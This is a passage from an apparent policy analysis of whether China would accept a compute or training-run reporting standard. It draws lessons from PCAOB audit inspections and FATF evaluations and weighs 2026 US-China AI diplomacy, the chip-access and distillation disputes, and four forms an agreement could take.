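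Chinese companies were listed in New York for years while Beijing kept US audit inspectors out. Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* reports that mainland China and Hong Kong were the only places in the world that had not allowed inspections, and that officials cited national security and confidentiality. The concern had some basis, since an auditor's file on an oil company or a telecom operator can include contracts with the state. A 2013 memorandum let the PCAOB request audit papers for individual investigations, but the board complained that Chinese cooperation was still insufficient.

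In 2020 the coffee chain Luckin, then listed on Nasdaq, admitted that it had invented sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if China blocked the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Hundreds of Chinese companies were at risk. In 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong.

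Beijing signed an agreement on 26 August 2022, 20 months after the law passed. Under it, the PCAOB alone decides which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, according to The Accountant. Inspectors can see complete working papers, keep the information they need and question the accountants.

The Chinese securities regulator instead stressed that the agreement bound both sides equally, that the Americans would obtain papers through Chinese regulators, that Chinese officials would take part in interviews, and that special procedures would apply to personal data. The American and Chinese accounts are compatible because the PCAOB chooses what to see and Chinese officials then provide it.

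Beijing also reduced the material available to American inspectors. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. In 2023 China revised its secrecy rules for companies listing abroad. The new rules dropped a requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections, but companies need approval before they give their auditors documents containing state secrets or the "work secrets" of state bodies. Officials can therefore keep sensitive material out of the files that American inspectors review.

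### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB tested the agreement at once. According to its fact sheet, it gave Chinese officials a list of witnesses on 22 August 2022, a few days before the signing, and had finished taking testimony by 11 November. Less than 12 weeks is fast for a government known for slow legal assistance. In December the board declared that it had complete access for the first time, and said it would reconsider immediately if China obstructed that access.

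Once inspectors had access, they found "numerous deficiencies" in the audits, according to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, covered eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven of them, inspectors found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. The sample was small, and the PCAOB often finds many faults on a first visit, but the findings show that Beijing had not arranged for the inspectors to see only good work.

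Penalties followed in November 2023, when the board sanctioned three China-based firms and four individuals, with fines totalling $7.9 million (PCAOB's *All International Updates*). In July 2025 it barred a small Hong Kong firm for violations that included work for Luckin (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025)). China let a foreign regulator punish accountants based on files held in China, and the agreement stayed in force.

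The agreement was still working in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to mainland China by a PCAOB chairman, and that the American side said it would not lower its standards there. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) adds that Washington is scrutinising the agreement more closely. Congress also strengthened the threat behind the agreement in December 2022, when it cut the law's three-year limit to two.

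### What moved Beijing

The threat to market access is the clearest reason China allowed the audit inspections. American law had required them since 2002, but 18 years of requests and negotiations achieved little. A law with a deadline and an automatic penalty then secured access within two years. The PCAOB's chair at the time credited the leverage Congress had created, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. She had an obvious reason to praise Congress, but the timing supports her explanation.

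FATF's threat is less direct. It can put a country with serious failings on its "grey list" or "black list", which makes banks elsewhere wary of that country's companies. *China Needs to Do Better Collecting Data on Money Laundering, Agency Says* (Caixin Global, 2019) cites a source close to the regulators who said these lists left countries no option but to enforce the standards. The source is anonymous, but China's grades make the claim plausible. Under FATF's procedures at the time, a country could trigger the review that can lead to the grey list with either 20 technical grades of partially compliant or worse, or nine results rated moderate or low, at least two of them low. China narrowly missed both thresholds, with 18 such grades and eight such results, four of them low.

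Status and reciprocity probably helped too. China has been a full member of FATF since 2007, and a Chinese official, Liu Xiangmin, became its president in mid-2019, months after the critical evaluation. China also takes part in evaluating other countries. Its delegation attended the October 2025 plenary that adopted the first reports of the new round, according to CAMLMAC's *Chinese Delegation Attends the Fourth Plenary of the FATF-XXXIV*. Reciprocity in the audit agreement is mostly formal, since few American companies list in China, but Beijing still wanted it in the text.

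Beijing also kept control over how information reached foreign reviewers in both cases. FATF's evaluators did not leave with customer files. American inspectors read individual files, but only after a Chinese regulator has handed them over.

Criticism without a serious penalty had much less effect. FATF raised the Egmont application in three consecutive reports, but China did not act, because the issue affected only part of one of its 40 grades. The 2013 audit memorandum set no penalty for delay.

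The events of August 2022 show how a penalty can affect Beijing's willingness to cooperate. Beijing suspended cooperation on criminal cases in response to the Pelosi visit, but only three weeks later it signed the audit agreement. The suspension had few consequences for Beijing, while refusing the inspectors could have forced hundreds of its companies out of the American market.

### Where the comparisons break down

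Both governments want to stop money laundering, and China gains directly from cooperation, since it recovered 8.64 billion yuan of illicit money from more than 90 countries between 2014 and 2016. Training-run reports would rarely help China catch anyone it wants to catch. They could help if a criminal or terrorist group trained a dangerous model on rented chips, which both governments would want to stop. But most reports would concern ordinary companies whose success one government wants and the other fears. Cooperation on money laundering earned only a "moderate" grade despite the shared interest, so cooperation on training runs will probably be worse.

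Audit papers are sensitive in a different way from training-run reports. They mostly describe past transactions at companies that chose to sell shares to Americans. The PCAOB wants to protect investors, whose trust benefits a well-audited Chinese company. A training-run report describes work in progress at a company that may have no American business. Its reader may be trying to slow that company down and, unlike the PCAOB, might be able to tighten chip controls.

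Companies could also leave the audit regime. When PetroChina gave up its New York listing, the PCAOB could no longer inspect its later audits, and Beijing could open the remaining files at less risk. A standard that covers every large cluster in China offers no similar way to leave. That makes it harder for Beijing to accept, and gives officials a reason to move their most sensitive labs into computing centres exempt as military sites.

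The biggest difference is the penalty. The threat of delisting worked because Chinese companies stood to lose access to a valuable market. The equivalent for compute would be losing access to American chips, but the United States can't easily threaten that because it already restricts access for other reasons, and the remote access rule restricts it further. FATF's lists also work because banks worldwide respond to them, while no comparable group of countries would refuse to trade compute with China over missing reports.

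### Predictions that survive

Some features of the record come from how the Chinese state is organised, whatever the subject, and these should carry over to compute.

**China would probably write the rules well before its companies followed them.** It raised 11 FATF grades in less than four years by changing laws and procedures. A compute standard should therefore grade companies' compliance separately from the rules from the start. Evaluators could draw 50 customer files at random from each large cloud provider and compare the registered owner with the company that pays the bill. With the Chinese authority's consent, they could also have a newly formed shell company try to rent 751 of the sample report's chips, just over the American threshold, and see whether the provider asks who controls the company.

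The beneficial-owner field would probably be the least reliable part of the report. China's system for identifying beneficial owners was weak in law and practice in 2019, and the rules still had gaps in 2022. Washington should not treat a missing or wrong owner as proof of bad faith, because Chinese banks have also struggled to identify owners.

Beijing would insist that every record pass through a Chinese authority, but it might let outsiders choose which records to see. The PCAOB picks its audits without Chinese input, which is the most encouraging precedent for letting inspectors open a random sample of training-run reports. The prediction that outsiders might choose is less certain than the others, because Beijing gave the PCAOB that choice under a threat that compute negotiators do not have.

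China would probably let foreign evaluators visit. It has already let an IMF-led team grade its financial system, and has accepted the published results even when they were poor. Evaluators would be asking for something similar if they studied how MIIT checks cloud providers and left customer files in China, but a visit to a data centre would be a bigger request.

Taiwan would complicate any formal membership. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so other governments would want it in a compute body. The Egmont dispute suggests that China might then stay out, even though doing so causes small and permanent harm to its reputation. But China belongs to FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific, where Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei". Drafters could copy that arrangement, or let governments exchange reports through bilateral agreements without a common membership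 list.

Beijing dropped its national security objection to audit inspections in 2022, but that does not mean it will drop the same objection to compute reports. In 2022 it could first take the most sensitive companies out of inspectors' reach, and it faced a threat with a deadline against hundreds of the others. Without those two conditions, its long refusal before 2020 is a better guide than the 2022 agreement.

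## The political price and the forms an agreement could take

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Neither government appears to have proposed exchanging training-run reports. In the same months, disputes over chips and copied models made such an exchange harder for either government to defend at home.

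### What the two governments agreed

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). More than two years passed without another official round.

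Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

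In September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A few days later, hours before receiving Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). The White House nevertheless announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But it is unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would give (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

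The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

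The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither point. It says Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but a drafter should not treat the guardrails as a Chinese commitment until Beijing has put them in writing.

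Washington has also ruled out some kinds of agreement. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had welcomed dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, which is friendlier to a common standard, but coordination could mean almost anything, and he did not offer to share data or admit inspectors.

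### The disputes over chips and copied models

The US Commerce Department announced the remote access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026).

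These complaints echo the wording of China's 2021 blocking rules and Decree 835. The ministries may have chosen their words to keep both options open, though that is an inference. Bessent said after the summit that remote access "has been curtailed", which does not suggest that he would trade the rule away.

The other dispute is about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had copied American models this way. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale"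 distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors.

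A compute standard would do little to settle the dispute over distillation. A company that distils a model gets the outputs by using the model, often through ordinary accounts, and the provider of its training chips may not know. Distillation can also reduce the compute a developer needs, which could keep a training run below the reporting threshold. If members of Congress consider distillation the main problem, they may see customer checks on chips as a large concession for little benefit.

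### The price for Beijing

Chinese leaders would have to explain why foreigners may check on an industry they call strategic. They have accepted outside scrutiny of banks and auditors, but the timing is worse here because Beijing has just called a similar American rule coercion. The standard would have a similar chip threshold and similar questions about who owns the customer. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators already say that Washington asked for AI talks because it fears losing its lead. Beijing could probably defend the standard only if American cloud companies filed the same form about American labs.

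The chip fields carry a separate risk. In November Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" on chips and had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s. Beijing can leave such remarks unanswered, but its labs' reports would show whether he was right. Strong results could also harm China, because Washington would have a reason to restrict chipmaking equipment if Huawei's chips proved better than expected.

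China also has its own diplomatic project to protect. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference there. Some people in Washington see the organisation as a reply to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. A compute standard written mainly by Western governments would compete with the new organisation, so Beijing might ask to develop the rules in Shanghai instead.

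### The price for Washington

The United States would first have to regulate its own companies. No American rule in force requires a cloud company to report an American lab's training run, so Washington has no such reports to exchange. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence, and he might see a reporting duty for American labs as that kind of regulation.

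Even a voluntary scheme has caused unease in the industry. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, for classified tests of the models' cyber abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that many people in the industry are uncomfortable with classified testing, and that some fear even voluntary review will turn into licensing.

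Companies that are wary of showing a model to their own government would almost certainly resist sending their training dates and chip counts to Beijing. This is an inference, since no major lab seems to have commented on such an exchange. Anthropic did, however, refuse a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The companies do support some sharing. In September OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could report threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But a warning about a flaw reveals much less than a notice that a lab has just started its largest training run.

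Congress could block an exchange, or refuse to pass the law that the Commerce Department would probably need to forward American reports. Members of Congress have instead proposed tougher limits on chip sales and on who may use American technology in third-country data centres. Morrison Foerster notes that observers expected intense congressional oversight of chip diversion even before the remote access rule.

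Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Democrats may be more willing than Trump to make American labs report, but it is unclear whether they would let those reports go to China. The atmosphere is also poor. Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Beijing calls the spying allegation groundless.

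### How much exchange analysts think possible

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks cooperation can exist alongside competition if it starts small. Xiao would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and suggests a joint technical group on testing methods, incident reporting and responsible release. Xiao's conditions include that governments avoid new technology restrictions immediately before talks, a condition Washington did not meet in November. Xiao also faults Beijing for not publishing its own agenda.

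Several American analysts want something similar. Singer supports talks on how to test models for extreme risks, with clear limits on what each side reveals. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend "parallel" action, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would describe its safety practices without making its own conduct depend on the other's. Their example is November 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each leader stated a policy his country would have followed anyway.

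Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more ambitious agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this treats the talks as arms control, and that the two sides don't trust each other enough for that.

Other observers expect little. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for competition. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future engagement would do no more than limit risks.

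The optimists and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to. Singer, Xiao, and MacCarthy and Schonander all argue for sharing methods, and none proposes sharing records about named customers. Their work therefore supports a common set of rules much better than it supports an exchange of reports.

Asia Society's briefing identifies a more practical obstacle, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both governments, the ability to test frontier models lies mostly with people who have little power rather than with the powerful agencies. Lack of expertise should be less of a problem for a compute standard, because counting chips and checking owners is easier than judging what a model can do. Authority would still be a problem. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks for the United States, but reports would naturally go to the Commerce Department. A Chinese delegation could promise very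 little without MIIT, the CAC and, for military customers, the Central Military Commission.

### Four forms of agreement

The governments could adopt the same rules without exchanging information, exchange national totals, send reports to a neutral body, or send each other full reports on named customers. Nobody appears to have negotiated any of these options or estimated their cost. In the table, the column on Chinese law is based on the statutes, while the last two columns are largely inference.

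| Form | Main changes in China | What the other government sees | How cheating would show | What Beijing would probably want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national rules | An MIIT reporting order, with rules on owners, payment and resale | The text of the rules | Rarely, through whistleblowers or intelligence | The same duties for American clouds and labs |
| Exchange of totals | The same, plus a decision to publish the totals | The number of large runs and their combined compute | Labs release more large models than the totals allow | American totals, and a promise not to use China's to set chip controls |
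| Reports to a neutral body | A compute catalogue, an agreement approving the transfers, and a ruling that the reports are not work secrets | Findings on whether China is complying | Staff compare reports with bills and power records | A say in the body's staff and location, and easier renting abroad |
| Full exchange of named reports | All of these, plus clearance to send exact chip numbers and owners' names to a rival government | Every field | The rival compares reports with its own intelligence | Access to better chips, or an end to the remote access rule |

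**Parallel national rules** would require more of the United States than of China. China already licenses its cloud providers and makes them verify customers' names, and MIIT could write most of the missing rules itself. The United States would need a new duty covering American labs. Without one, China could fairly say that only it had changed its law.

This form also fits best with what the governments have already said. Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep non-state actors away from powerful models, and a rule that stops an unidentified buyer from renting 10,000 chips directly serves that aim. In Shenzhen, Xi praised cooperation against telecom and online fraud and said it could go deeper. The Chinese law that requires cloud providers to check identities is an anti-fraud law, so negotiators could plausibly present customer checks as an extension of that work. That would be easier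 for both leaders to argue for than monitoring each other's labs.

The weakness is that neither side would know whether the other enforced its rules. Visits by foreign evaluators could help, but they would bring back some of the political difficulty that this form is meant to avoid.

**Exchanging totals** would give each government a number to question. It should be legally simple if MIIT published the figure for everyone, since a published total would no longer be restricted data and no company would be handing anything to a foreign agency. But a total is a poor way to find a hidden run. At 40 per cent utilisation, China's official AI compute could perform this much work in 90 days:

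2,185 × 10^18 operations a second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^27 operations

The sample run of 3.1 × 10^25 is less than half a per cent of that. Independent estimates of China's compute are far too rough for an outsider to notice a missing run of this size.

Finished models offer a better check. Suppose MIIT reported two runs above 10^25 operations in a year, and Chinese labs then released five open-weight models that each needed about 2 × 10^25, judging by their size and training data. Washington could ask about the other three. The explanation could be innocent, such as runs that took place abroad or in the previous year. The check would miss any model that a lab never released. It would also be less useful to Beijing, because the leading American labs keep their models' sizes private. Beijing might therefore ask Washington for more, such as a breakdown of the American total by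 size of run.

**A neutral body** would find more cheating, because its staff could open individual reports and add up a customer's orders across providers. China would have to change more of its laws, but US opposition may be the bigger obstacle. Kratsios rejected something close to a body that receives reports from many countries, and Stan reports that the US has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. MacCarthy and Schonander would accept a global forum only if it stayed "rigidly non-regulatory".

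A small joint office that read reports and issued no rules might avoid that objection. Its location would be contentious, since Washington would be unlikely to accept Shanghai and Beijing would not accept an American city. Beijing would probably ask for relief from the remote access rule in return for exposing its labs to outsiders. BIS could, for example, make it easier to license data centres whose Chinese customers' reports were complete and accurate.

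**Full exchange** would reveal the most but is the least likely form of agreement. Beijing would want chips in return, and H200 licences alone would probably not be enough, given how few H200s it has ordered. Chinese companies depend much more on the chips they rent abroad, so suspending the remote access rule is probably the most valuable concession Washington could offer.

Among American analysts, Singer opposes any "chips for safety" deal, and MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States should not even contemplate exchanging more powerful chips for Chinese restraint. Washington would value named reports largely because they would help it enforce chip controls, while Beijing would send them only if those controls were relaxed. A deal that satisfied Beijing would therefore remove much of Washington's reason for wanting it, a problem that better bargaining would not solve.

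The incident channel could be a step between parallel rules and an exchange of totals. The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident, so they could include the use of a false identity to rent a large cluster. The government that discovered such a case would send the other the date, the approximate compute and the method of deception, without naming the provider or any honest customer. These cases should be rare, and reporting them would reveal little about either country's leading labs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, although tariffs are likely to take up much of that meeting.
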